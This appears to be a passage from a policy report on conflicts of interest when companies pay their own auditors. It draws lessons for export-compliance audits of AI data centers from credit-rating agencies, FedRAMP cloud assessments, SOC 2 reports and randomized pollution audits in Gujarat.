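A data-center operator could get similar help from an auditor who offered a trial review first. There is nothing wrong with telling the operator that it needs better locks, but it is different to say that the auditor will accept a register entry as proof of ownership, because the operator then knows it doesn't have to investigate ownership any further.

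### Adjustments to the model's results

Griffin and Tang studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and rated by one of the three major agencies. Their later work identifies the agency as S&P. For each CDO, they compared the share that could be rated AAA under the agency's model with the share the agency rated AAA. They called the difference an adjustment.

Griffin and Tang found that 84% of the adjustments were upward, and that on average they added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share. In a $500 million CDO, a 12-point upward adjustment moves $60 million into the top tranche. If the model had allowed $290 million of AAA notes, $210 million of lower tranches would have absorbed losses before the AAA investors did. After the adjustment, only $150 million would.

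The agency made the biggest adjustments where its model was least favorable. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, the average AAA share under the model was 42.6%, and the agency added 26.8 percentage points. In the fifth with the highest results, the agency added almost nothing.

An agency may have good reasons to depart from its model, such as an experienced manager or insurance against losses. Griffin and Tang found that several such reasons did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also had more downgrades later, which should not have happened if the analysts had been adding useful information.

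The agency had also relaxed its definition of AAA. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA notes met only the agency's AA standard, one grade lower. Griffin and Tang concluded in the published version of 2012 that, given both the adjustments and this lower standard, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating, three full grades lower.

The study had no comparison group of similar CDOs with ratings paid for by investors, so it can't isolate the effect of who pays the way the 1974 comparison can. It is better evidence of how much a professional's discretion can change a result when the client wants a particular answer.

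### Choosing a lenient agency or pressuring a strict one

Auditor shopping can produce a clean report even if every auditor is honest, as the calculation with three auditors showed. Griffin and colleagues tested whether this also explained the CDO ratings. If the agencies had been honest and banks had simply picked the most favorable ones, a CDO with two AAA ratings should have been safer than a CDO with one, because two agencies had approved it.

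Across 2,790 CDOs, AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P performed worse than those rated by only one, although investors had accepted lower yields on the tranches with two ratings.

For 716 of the CDOs, the researchers could see both agencies' assumptions. The agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying debts were to default differed by an average of 30.3%, and their estimates of how closely the defaults would be linked differed by 57.2%. Yet of the tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, 96.3% by value had AAA ratings from both.

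The agencies seem to have reached the same grades partly by adjusting to each other. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA notes than S&P's, S&P raised its result by about 7%. When S&P's assumptions were more generous by the same amount, Moody's raised its result by about 3.5%. Griffin and colleagues call this "catering", meaning an agency lowers its standard to keep the client. They caution that their estimates only approximate how the agencies influenced each other.

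This is a problem for any remedy that relies on disclosure alone. If BIS knew that three auditors had examined a site and only one had passed it, it could discount the pass. But if all three had relaxed their standards to compete for the work, BIS would see three passes and no sign that the standards had dropped. A second audit is therefore much weaker evidence when the operator chooses the auditor than when BIS does.

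### Model errors, reputation and ratings paid for by investors

Some of the mistakes in CDO ratings would probably have happened no matter who paid for the ratings. Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz's *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010) notes that the agencies rated these products with error-prone simulations. It links 64% of the downgrades of such products in 2007 and 2008 to securities backed by home-equity loans or first mortgages. A model that underestimated the chance of house prices falling everywhere at once would have caused the same error in thousands of ratings.

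Luo, Tang and Wang (2016) estimated in *A Little Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing* that, with more advanced assumptions about linked defaults and adequate data, the amount of CDO notes that qualified for AAA would have been 13% lower on average. Honest error therefore seems to have been a substantial cause too. The two causes could have worked together, because an agency had little commercial reason to look for an error that pleased its clients.

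The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the issuer-pays model. It found that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, higher-rated ones defaulted less often over ten years. So the agencies could still rank securities roughly correctly, but every grade may have been too high. Ranking is of little help to BIS if an audit ends in a pass or a fail, because a lower standard would let more bad sites pass.

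The agencies had spent decades building reputations that should have restrained them. John Coffee's *Ratings Reform* (2011) blames the failure on the combination of payment by issuers, a market shared by a few large agencies, and near-immunity from lawsuits. In the inequality used earlier, the last two reduce L, the auditor's loss if a missed violation comes to light. Clients have few other agencies to turn to after a scandal, and investors recover little in court. If BIS approved only three or four firms to audit data centers, it could give them the same protection from competition.

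The record of ratings paid for by investors is mixed. Griffin and colleagues cite studies finding that Egan-Jones, a small agency that charged investors, produced better corporate ratings than its issuer-paid rivals, and that competition from it improved S&P's ratings. But Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones also tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Investors who must hold extra capital against low-rated bonds benefit from a generous rating on a risky bond because they can collect the high yield without holding the extra capital.

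Fazeli's finding supports Partnoy's argument that the legal benefit can distort ratings no matter who pays for them. It also means that changing the payer works only if the new payer wants accurate results. If an exporter pays for a data-center audit instead of the operator, the exporter still wants the sale to go through. BIS has no stake in the sale, though its officials may come under political pressure to approve it.

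### The proposal to assign raters

In May 2010 the Senate voted to stop issuers from choosing who gave the first rating to mortgage securities, CDOs and similar products. Under Senator Al Franken's amendment, a board with a majority of investors would have assigned an agency to each new product. The issuer would still have paid for that rating and could have bought more from agencies of its choice, but investors would have had at least one rating from an agency the issuer had not picked.

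That July, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis, with a study in place of the amendment. The U.S. Code's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* required the SEC to examine the conflicts of interest in both issuer-paid and subscriber-paid ratings, and whether it was feasible for a public or private body to assign the agencies. The SEC then had to set up an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate.

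The SEC published its study in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, the study set out three options: assigning rating agencies, changing an existing program meant to help other agencies rate the same products, or paying agencies in ways that reward accuracy. The study proposed only a roundtable as the next step and, according to the Center for Financial Stability's *SEC Issues Special Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings*, made no definitive recommendations.

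Congress had left the decision to an agency that was not convinced it should act. The plan also faced serious practical objections. An agency with guaranteed work has less reason to improve its ratings, and investors may mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement. The board could give more work to the more accurate agencies, but someone would have to decide how to measure accuracy, and a rating's accuracy may take years to become clear. Kane (2020), an SEC official, noted that the law forbids the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them.

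Issuers still choose and pay the agencies in 2026. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists reports up to April 2026 but no further study of assignment. Federal approval still matters commercially. In August 2026 the SEC declined to register Egan-Jones to rate asset-backed and government securities, and Egan-Jones (2026) said it had applied "at the request of clients".

The SEC never tried assignment, so the proposal's failure is little evidence about whether assignment works. Economists have tested random assignment on pollution auditors in India. BIS would avoid some of the SEC's difficulties, since the results of a data-center audit are easier to check than credit ratings.

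### Future defaults and present facts

A credit rating is a forecast, so a single default cannot prove it wrong. Suppose an agency says that each of 100 bonds has a 1% chance of default, when the true chance is 2%. If the defaults are unrelated, there is still a 40% chance that at most one bond will default, and the agency will appear right.

An export-compliance audit mostly concerns present facts, so BIS could test an auditor with a backcheck, a second, unannounced audit of the same site. If the auditor reports 5,000 chips and a backcheck the next morning finds 4,900, either someone moved 100 chips overnight or one of the counts is wrong. A rating agency's critics had to wait for the housing market to collapse to test its ratings. But without a backcheck, BIS may never learn of a forbidden customer, whereas investors always notice a default.

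The contrast between forecasts and facts is weaker for customer ownership than for chips. Whether a Chinese company owns the Malaysian operator's customer is a fact, but the auditor may have to judge whether incomplete records are good enough. If the audit contract requires the auditor to judge whether the operator's customer screening is "adequate", the auditor has much the same discretion as S&P's analysts had. The auditor has less discretion if the contract requires them to name every customer's ultimate owner, cite the document that proves it and list the customers for whom no such document exists.

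## Cloud security assessors hired by the companies they assess

The firms that assess cloud services for the US government do much the same job as an export-compliance auditor. They examine data centers, read access logs and test who can reach the machines, and the company they assess pays them. FedRAMP has relied on these firms for more than a decade, and BIS planned to use them in the AI Diffusion Rule's security annex. They are the closest working precedent for operator-paid audits of AI data centers.

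### How FedRAMP certifies a cloud service

In 2011 the Obama administration told federal agencies to use cloud services whenever a secure, reliable and cost-effective one was available. Each agency had been vetting these services separately, so the administration created FedRAMP to let one review serve every agency. According to FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*, the program's founding memorandum called for "independent, third-party assessments" of cloud companies' security.

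A cloud service goes through four steps:

1. A private body, the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), accredits the assessor, and FedRAMP adds the firm to its list of recognized assessors.
2. The cloud company picks a firm from the list and signs a private contract with it. The government is not a party to the contract and does not see the price.
3. The assessor tests the service's security and writes up the results, traditionally with a recommendation on whether to approve it.
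4. Government reviewers examine the results. On the traditional path, a federal agency that wants the service does this first, and FedRAMP then decides whether to authorize it for the whole government. (Since 2026 FedRAMP has called this "certification".) On a newer path, FedRAMP reviews the service without a sponsoring agency.

The cloud company repeats the assessment every year. On the traditional path, an agency can start using the service after its own review, without waiting for FedRAMP's.

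Government reviewers should catch what a lenient assessor leaves out, but there are few of them. A 2026 ProPublica investigation found that FedRAMP had about two dozen employees and a yearly budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Around 2020, the Government Accountability Office found that some agencies' reviews were poor. FedRAMP authorized many of the services those agencies had reviewed even though details were missing.

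### Microsoft's GCC High

ProPublica investigated Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a set of Microsoft services, including email and Teams, for sensitive government data. Its reporters used internal FedRAMP memos, emails and meeting minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors.

Microsoft hired an assessor for GCC High, and the Justice Department did its own review and approved the product for its own use by early 2020. The application reached FedRAMP that April. Reviewers there asked for diagrams showing how data travels between servers and where Microsoft's systems encrypt and decrypt it. Microsoft said diagramming every service was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with email. Some months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where data was encrypted as it traveled. Reviewers told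 ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided the level of detail they had requested.

John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with the government, agreed that "there was always something missing", but blamed FedRAMP for never setting a standard for the diagrams. Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout and found other ways to share the information.

Coalfire and then Kratos assessed Microsoft's GCC High. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 both firms privately admitted it was "difficult to impossible" to get what they needed from Microsoft for a proper assessment. Kratos still recommended the product. FedRAMP thought Kratos should push Microsoft harder, so it put the firm on a corrective action plan, which can end in the loss of accreditation.

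Kratos disagreed with that decision, though it gave some of its assessors more training. It stands by its recommendation, denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted every diagram FedRAMP required. Coalfire declined to answer ProPublica's questions.

In October 2023, FedRAMP ended the review and told Microsoft to start over if it still wanted authorization. Over three and a half years, FedRAMP staff had spent 480 hours on the product, equivalent to 12 weeks of full-time work for one person. They had also held 18 technical sessions with the company.

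Microsoft and the Justice Department objected. At a meeting that December, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the assessor and the department, and the department's chief information officer supported him. FedRAMP's new director reopened the review in 2024 with a different team. The team reviewed only two of the many services, email and Teams, and found fundamental problems in how Microsoft looked for security flaws and how quickly it fixed them. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". Microsoft says FedRAMP never gave it this feedback.

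FedRAMP authorized Microsoft's GCC High on December 26, 2024, with conditions, and warned agencies of unknown risks in a cover report. Its team had noted that a refusal would affect the agencies already using the product. Microsoft says it has met the conditions.

### Payment, access and the power to refuse

Microsoft's paying its own assessor explains only part of what happened with GCC High. If FedRAMP had assigned Kratos to the job and paid the fee itself, Kratos would not have risked losing a client and could have put any doubts in its official report, but it would still have lacked the diagrams. FedRAMP's own reviewers, whom Microsoft did not pay, asked for the diagrams for three years without getting what they wanted.

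An assessor who lacks access can still be independent if they report that the evidence was not available, as KPMG did at Wirecard, and let readers judge the gap. Lack of access compromises independence only if the assessor knows the evidence is inadequate and recommends the product anyway. The former reviewer's account implies that Kratos did this, but it is one anonymous person's recollection, and Kratos may have received more material after 2020. Both sides could be partly right if Microsoft supplied every diagram the written rules required and the reviewers wanted more.

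FedRAMP's inability to refuse was a separate problem. By late 2024 its reviewers were independent enough to reach a harsh conclusion about GCC High, and they did, but rejecting the product would have disrupted the Justice Department and other agencies that had adopted it during the review. A better-paid or more independent assessor would not have changed this. A rule against using the product before FedRAMP finished its review might have prevented the problem, but agencies would then have waited years for it.

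All three problems could arise at the Malaysian data center. The auditor might keep quiet about the customer's owner to protect the $400,000 fee. Or the auditor might ask for the ownership file and be told that a confidentiality clause forbids sharing it. Or BIS might receive a frank report a year after the 5,000 chips went into service, when the operator has loans to repay and the host government wants the site to stay open. BIS could refuse more easily before the chips ship. It is also in a better position than FedRAMP was, because the US government doesn't run its email on the operator's machines.

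GCC High also shows how an assessment can miss something left out of the security plan. The Justice Department required US citizens to maintain its systems unless it granted a waiver, but Microsoft used engineers based in China to service them. Microsoft's written security plan for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers, though the company says it told department officials about them before 2020. A Justice Department employee said officials learned of the practice from ProPublica in 2025. An assessor who checks a system against its security plan has little reason to look for people the plan omits. A data-center auditor could address this by starting with the administrator logs and checking who each account belongs to and where that person works.

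### The private channel to the regulator

FedRAMP knew that cloud companies paid their assessors, so it invited assessors such as Coalfire and Kratos to share in confidence any criticism they were unwilling to raise with the client or put in an official report. People who worked with FedRAMP told ProPublica that these private conversations revealed security problems the government might otherwise never have known about.

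A confidential warning lowers q, the chance of losing the client in the earlier inequality, because the client doesn't know who gave it. Even a self-interested auditor then has less reason to stay silent. A channel for such warnings costs almost nothing to set up, and the operator can keep paying the auditor.

But a regulator needs such a channel only if it expects assessors to leave things out of their reports. The same people told ProPublica that the channel undermined the whole idea of independent assessment. Anyone else who relies on the official report also knows less than the regulator. Agencies that adopted GCC High during the review could presumably read Kratos's recommendation but not the private doubts. In export control, BIS might hear that an auditor never saw the customer's ownership records, while the operator's lenders and the Malaysian government read a clean report.

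Private discussions also put the cloud company at a disadvantage, because it cannot correct a problem or rebut a mistaken criticism it hasn't heard about. Microsoft says it knows of no such discussions and saw no need for any. Kratos says it worked openly with FedRAMP and doesn't regard their talks as a back channel.

The General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that houses FedRAMP, did not answer questions about the channel, but said the correct process is for assessors to state problems formally so that the company can fix them. It also denied that the program creates "an inherent conflict of interest" for auditors who meet their ethical and contractual duties. GSA thus assumes that a conflict exists only when an auditor gives in to it. IESBA's code treats the client's fee as a threat even when the auditor behaves well. If GSA were right that no such threat existed, FedRAMP would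 have had little reason to invite confidential warnings.

Information given in private is also hard for the regulator to use. If FedRAMP had rejected GCC High because of what Kratos said in confidence, Microsoft could have pointed to Kratos's written recommendation. Bergin made a similar argument to ProPublica, saying that if FedRAMP chooses its auditors and then refuses to accept their answers, "that's not a 'me' problem". A confidential warning is more useful to BIS as a reason to order a backcheck, because the second auditor's findings can go into a formal decision.

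### The Accenture indictment

Even an independent assessor with access to the system can fail if the client stages what the assessor sees. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former employee of Accenture, a consulting and technology company, over a cloud platform the company sold to the government. ProPublica reports that prosecutors accuse her of misleading federal agencies about the platform's security to help the company win and keep contracts. They also accuse her of trying to "influence and obstruct" the platform's outside assessors by hiding defects and telling others to conceal the system's true state during demonstrations.

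She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it brought the matter to the government's attention itself.

If the charges are true, the assessors' mistake resembled EY's at Wirecard, since both relied on evidence the client controlled. The remedy would be the same whoever paid the assessors. An assessor who chooses which machine to inspect, and when, is harder to fool than one who watches a prepared demonstration. At a data center, the auditor could pick 50 racks at random on the morning of the visit and log in to them directly.

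The case also shows that criminal law can be used against the operator's staff rather than its auditors. The threat of prosecution makes it riskier for staff to deceive auditors, which helps honest auditors get honest answers, but it does nothing about auditors who prefer not to ask. US prosecutors would also find it harder to bring such a case against a compliance manager in Malaysia.

### SOC 2 reports and Delve

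FedRAMP covers only services for the US government. Private customers usually ask a cloud company or data center for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report instead, which is a certified public accountant's opinion on how well the company protects its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the US profession's main membership body, sets the standard. A Type I report covers the design of a company's security measures on one date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether those measures worked over a period of months.

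No government office reviews a SOC 2 report before a company uses it to win business, so its reliability depends on the accountant. Dozens of software companies now sell tools that collect the evidence for these reports. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, some promise results in weeks or even hours and send their customers to accounting firms in their own networks. Accountants quoted in the article warned that this pressured firms to cut corners, and one described reports that were identical except for the client's logo.

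The article predates the best-known accusation of this kind. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023 and valued at about $300 million, sold software that it said used AI to make companies compliant in days. In March 2026, DeepDelver, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for a former customer, accused the company in *Delve* (2026) of writing auditors' conclusions for them. The writer had analyzed hundreds of draft reports that Delve had accidentally left publicly accessible.

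Of 494 draft SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same sentence about security software in the section where each company describes its own systems. Some drafts included the auditor's verdict before the customer had supplied a description of the company or a signature. All 259 Type II drafts stated that the auditor could not test certain measures because nothing had happened to trigger them. According to these drafts, none of the companies had had a security incident, lost a customer or made a significant change to its key staff.

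Shared wording proves little, since many companies use the same list of security measures, but the identical results are much harder to explain. Suppose each company had a 90% chance of getting through the period without a significant staff change. If the companies are unrelated, the chance that all 259 did so is

0.9²⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0000000000014

or about one in 700 billion. Even if the chance for each company were 99%, the chance for all of them would be only 7%. The results in the drafts therefore almost certainly came from a template and not from tests. This calculation cannot establish what the accountants did next. They could have tested the measures and corrected the text before signing, though DeepDelver alleges that they simply signed.

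Delve denies the accusations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company said that customers can choose their own auditor or one from its network of independent firms, that overlap between reports is normal when everyone follows the same standards, and that it does not prescribe the final reports. It has also said that auditors issue the reports and are responsible for the opinions, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). In a later reply, Delve said the posts mixed fabricated claims with cherry-picked screenshots. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, dropped the company, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Several customers announced that they were moving to competitors, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

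The allegations point to a kind of dependence that limits on client fees would miss. DeepDelver claims that over six months more than 99% of Delve's customers used one of two audit firms. An audit firm might have 300 clients that pay equal fees, 280 of whom came through one software company. Each client would provide about 0.3% of the firm's revenue, well under a 15% limit. But 93% of that revenue would depend on the software company, so the firm would have a strong incentive not to displease it.

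DeAngelo's theory assumes that an audit firm with many clients has more to lose from a scandal than from offending one client. That assumption fails if one intermediary can take all the clients away. This could happen in export control if a chip seller or compliance vendor recommended the same auditor to every operator it dealt with. BIS would have to ask auditors where their clients come from, as well as how much each one pays.

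### The accounting profession's response

In May 2026 the AICPA issued SOC 2 guidance for peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work (Journal of Accountancy, *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*). The compliance company CertPro explains that reviewers should examine several SOC 2 jobs at firms that do many of them, and look at how those firms use templates and software platforms. Reviewers need to compare several jobs because a template report can look sound when read alone.

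Lema AI's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* reports that the AICPA has also warned that it will act against members involved in the Delve affair if they broke professional standards, had no license or had not enrolled in peer review. It also points out that a new firm can sell reports for some time before its first review. A firm could in principle issue hundreds of weak reports in that time. The AICPA is also considering a quality badge for firms that do SOC work.

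These measures leave accountants checking one another. Peer review had already failed to stop Arthur Andersen. Accountant Blake Oliver wrote in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that oversight had not kept pace with the market. A peer reviewer who finds a bad SOC 2 report has less power than FedRAMP, which can refuse to accept an assessor's work at all.

### FedRAMP's rules for assessors in 2026

When FedRAMP rewrote its rules in June 2026, it kept the arrangement in which the cloud company hires and pays the assessor, but spelled out more of the conditions. The recognition rules require an assessor to pass a check by A2LA every year and a full reassessment every two years (FedRAMP 2026). An assessor that loses its recognition twice cannot regain it. Assessors must also report any foreign ownership or influence once a year, and any change in foreign ownership or control within 48 hours, a rule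 that BIS could copy almost word for word.

An assessor may not assess a cloud service within two years of giving advice on it. This addresses the self-review threat, but only for that service. As worded, the rule allows a firm to assess a company's email service while selling the company advice on its storage service, so the company could still reward a lenient assessor with other work. FedRAMP also requires assessments "that are not influenced by provider demands", which is a fair description of independence in fact but is hard for FedRAMP to observe.

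FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) improves assessors' access to evidence by requiring cloud companies to give them evidence that each security measure exists and works. Assessors must examine the measures at a technical level and not rely on documents or screenshots. The company "should" also provide technical explanations and demonstrations, but it doesn't have to. Assessors may no longer enforce "ghost rules", FedRAMP's term for demands that appear nowhere in its written requirements. This answers Microsoft's complaint that nobody had set a standard for the diagrams, but an assessor who wants a diagram must be able to name the rule that calls for it. If BIS wrote an audit standard on the same principle and forgot to list the records that prove who owns a customer, an operator could properly refuse to provide those records.

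According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, when FedRAMP itself does the official review, assessors no longer write a separate report or recommend for or against certification. They give their findings, including failures and disputes, to the cloud company, which puts them into its own file for FedRAMP. The company may change the presentation of the findings but not their meaning, and the assessor must check that the meaning hasn't changed.

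When assessors make no recommendation, a cloud company has less to gain from a friendly one, and FedRAMP's small staff has to reach its own verdict instead of relying on the assessor's. But the findings still go through the company that paid for them. FedRAMP expects assessors to take part in its review and explain their concerns, which gives them a more open way to speak up than the old private channel. However, they do so "alongside the cloud service provider", so an assessor who fears losing the client has to raise concerns in front of it. On the older path, agencies mostly still rely on the assessor's recommendation.

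### What an assessment costs

Congress requires FedRAMP to regularly review the cost of independent assessments. FedRAMP admitted in January 2026 that it had "no insight into these costs", because cloud companies and assessors settle them privately. FedRAMP's *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* proposed that companies report each assessment's price, hours, and start and end dates. A company that didn't comply could have been refused authorization or eventually lost it.

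FedRAMP dropped the plan five weeks later. According to FedRAMP's *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026), 30 commenters had responded, and the main objection was that the prices were private business information and irrelevant to security. Some warned that companies might falsify the figures. Others argued that cloud services differ so much in size and complexity that nobody could compare the costs. FedRAMP agreed that the requirement would be unreasonable. A week later FedRAMP (2026) also abandoned a plan to publish assessors' prices. Nearly all the industry commenters had raised concerns about that plan, though nearly all the agencies had welcomed it.

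The objection about comparison is reasonable for prices but weaker for hours. At an illustrative $250 an hour, the Malaysian operator's $400,000 buys 1,600 hours of work. If another firm charges $100,000 for the same site, that covers only 400 hours, and the firm will probably skip the slow work of tracing who owns the customers. If both firms had to state their hours, BIS could see this difference even when both reports were clean. Data centers are also easier to compare than cloud services, because an official can divide the hours by the number of chips or customers.

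Fee information would also help BIS enforce any limit on how much of an auditor's revenue may come from one client. If BIS ever wanted to pay auditors itself, it would need to know what a thorough audit costs. FedRAMP has overseen assessments of this kind for more than a decade but has only "limited publicly available information" on their price.

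## Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund

In 2009 and 2010, economists and the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat stopped some factories from choosing and paying their own auditors and let others continue. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results, which are the best evidence so far on whether auditors become more honest when the companies they audit no longer hire them.

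### The ordinary system in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Each highly polluting plant had to hire a private audit firm every year. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

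The system had several safeguards on paper. Auditors needed relevant science degrees, and the board recertified each team every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for an inaccurate report. The regulator also received every report, which neither the AI Diffusion Rule's annex nor the Justice Department's audit clause guaranteed.

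None of this made the audits reliable, as the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about $800. Some auditors were probably inventing readings because the fee did not cover the cost of taking them.

### What the researchers changed

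The study covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. The researchers had raised this money for the study, so the plants did not pay.
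3. Engineering colleges made backchecks, returning unannounced to measure the same pollutants at the same spots. They repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

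Near the end of the second year, the colleges also did backchecks at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports under each system with the colleges' measurements.

### Readings just below the legal limit

The results were clearest for dust and soot from factory boilers, which the law limits to 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but 59% did in the backchecks. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

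| Share of boiler readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose and paid their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as the gap between 39% and 14% in the table shows.

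Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. The firms therefore already knew how to measure pollution accurately. In DeAngelo's terms, the new system mainly made auditors more likely to look for violations and report them, rather than more skilled.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, reports this as a 28% cut in emissions. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

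Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The board saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so plants slightly over the limit had little reason to spend money on reducing pollution. More honest audits of data centers would likewise change operators' behavior only if operators expected BIS to act on the findings.

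### What the experiment cannot show

The researchers introduced assignment, central payment and backchecks together because they had too few plants to test each part separately. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

Two findings offer some evidence about the other parts. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as pay for accuracy began. Auditors who had recently had a backcheck also reported more accurately at plants still under the old system. Both findings are weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers did not randomize either of these factors.

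Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Without backchecks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor with little risk. If plants chose their own auditors, one known for leniency would still attract clients, even with occasional checks by the regulator.

The Indian policy blog gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a straw man, arguing that nobody should be surprised that auditors do better when the companies they audit don't select and pay them. It added that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works. The criticism is fair about novelty, but the old system is still a relevant comparison for export control, because audited companies also choose and pay FedRAMP's assessors and most SOC 2 auditors.

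The result is harder to apply to customer ownership. The backchecks in Gujarat worked because the colleges could measure emissions from the same chimney themselves, with the same instrument, whereas a second data-center auditor may only be able to read the same company register.

The experiment also lasted only two years, and outside researchers assigned the auditors at random. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the effect might fade if backcheckers began to collude with auditors.

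### What Gujarat kept and what it dropped

The board's leadership approved the reforms in 2012, but the High Court, which had ordered the original audits, had to agree to any change. Random assignment and fixed fees began across the state in early 2015. Software assigned the auditors so that officials could not choose who audited a plant.

J-PAL's announcement, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, said that auditors' work would also be double-checked. Four years later, the board still had not started on-site backchecks, 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reported in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or resistance from auditors, may have contributed. The state had therefore dropped the part that exposes false reports, and the experiment provides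 little evidence of how well the rest works alone.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the model but had not changed their systems by 2019. India's national government has since adopted part of the model. Its Environment Audit Rules of August 2025 call for a "random assignment method", according to the legal site TaxTMI. But companies can also hire auditors themselves to check their compliance, as Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports. The government wants outside auditors partly because nearly half of the posts at the state pollution boards are vacant.

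### Random auditors for Italian towns

The most similar later test took place in Italy, on a much larger scale. Each Italian municipality has professional auditors who review its budget, and until 2012 the mayor's majority on the council chose them. The national government then began assigning auditors by random draw, starting in each town when its current auditor's three-year term ended. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli 2022) compared towns that switched early with towns that switched later in a sample of 5,603 municipalities.

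Before the reform, 31% of the auditors lived in the town they audited and 57% got a second term. Afterwards both figures were about 1% or lower. Towns with randomly drawn auditors increased their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly by collecting more property tax.

The Italian reform didn't change the rules on auditors' pay, so it suggests that taking away the power to choose and reappoint an auditor can make a difference even if the source of the fee stays the same. But Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the audits. Italian auditors also advise on the budget while the town is preparing it, so some of the improvement may have come from better advice.

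The reform also met resistance, and in 2019 the large municipalities won back the right to appoint the head of their audit boards. If BIS assigned auditors, the largest data-center operators would probably be the first to ask for an exception.

### Car inspections in New York

A milder reform would fix the audit fee but still let companies pick the auditor. New York State has long done this with vehicle emissions tests. Private garages do the tests at a price set by the state, and drivers can go to any garage.

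*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages and other stations between 2007 and 2010. On average, 93% of cars passed. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, which the researchers equate to passing one in every 100 cars that should fail.

This is an association, and crowded neighborhoods differ from quiet ones in many ways. But stations that tested only their own fleets, and so had no customers to lose, were no more lenient when other stations were nearby. The association was also much stronger for older cars, whose tests were easier to manipulate.

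The station had more at stake than the $11 or $27 test fee, because a satisfied driver might return for repairs worth thousands of dollars a year. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year. Newly opened stations, which had to win customers quickly, responded most strongly to competition. Leniency persisted even though the state made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks in 2010 and suspended or revoked 175 licenses.

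When the state fixes the price, stations can't compete by charging less, so they have more reason to compete by being lenient. A fixed fee for data-center audits could have the same effect if operators still chose the auditor. BIS would also have to stop auditors from selling operators other services, because those services would play the same role as repairs do for the stations.

### A common fund for export-compliance audits

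A system for data centers could combine the four parts of Gujarat's system with Italy's procedure for drawing auditors at random. BIS would keep a roster of approved firms that can both inspect a data center and trace who owns a company. It would need the power to remove firms for poor work, as it can remove laboratories under the H200 rule.

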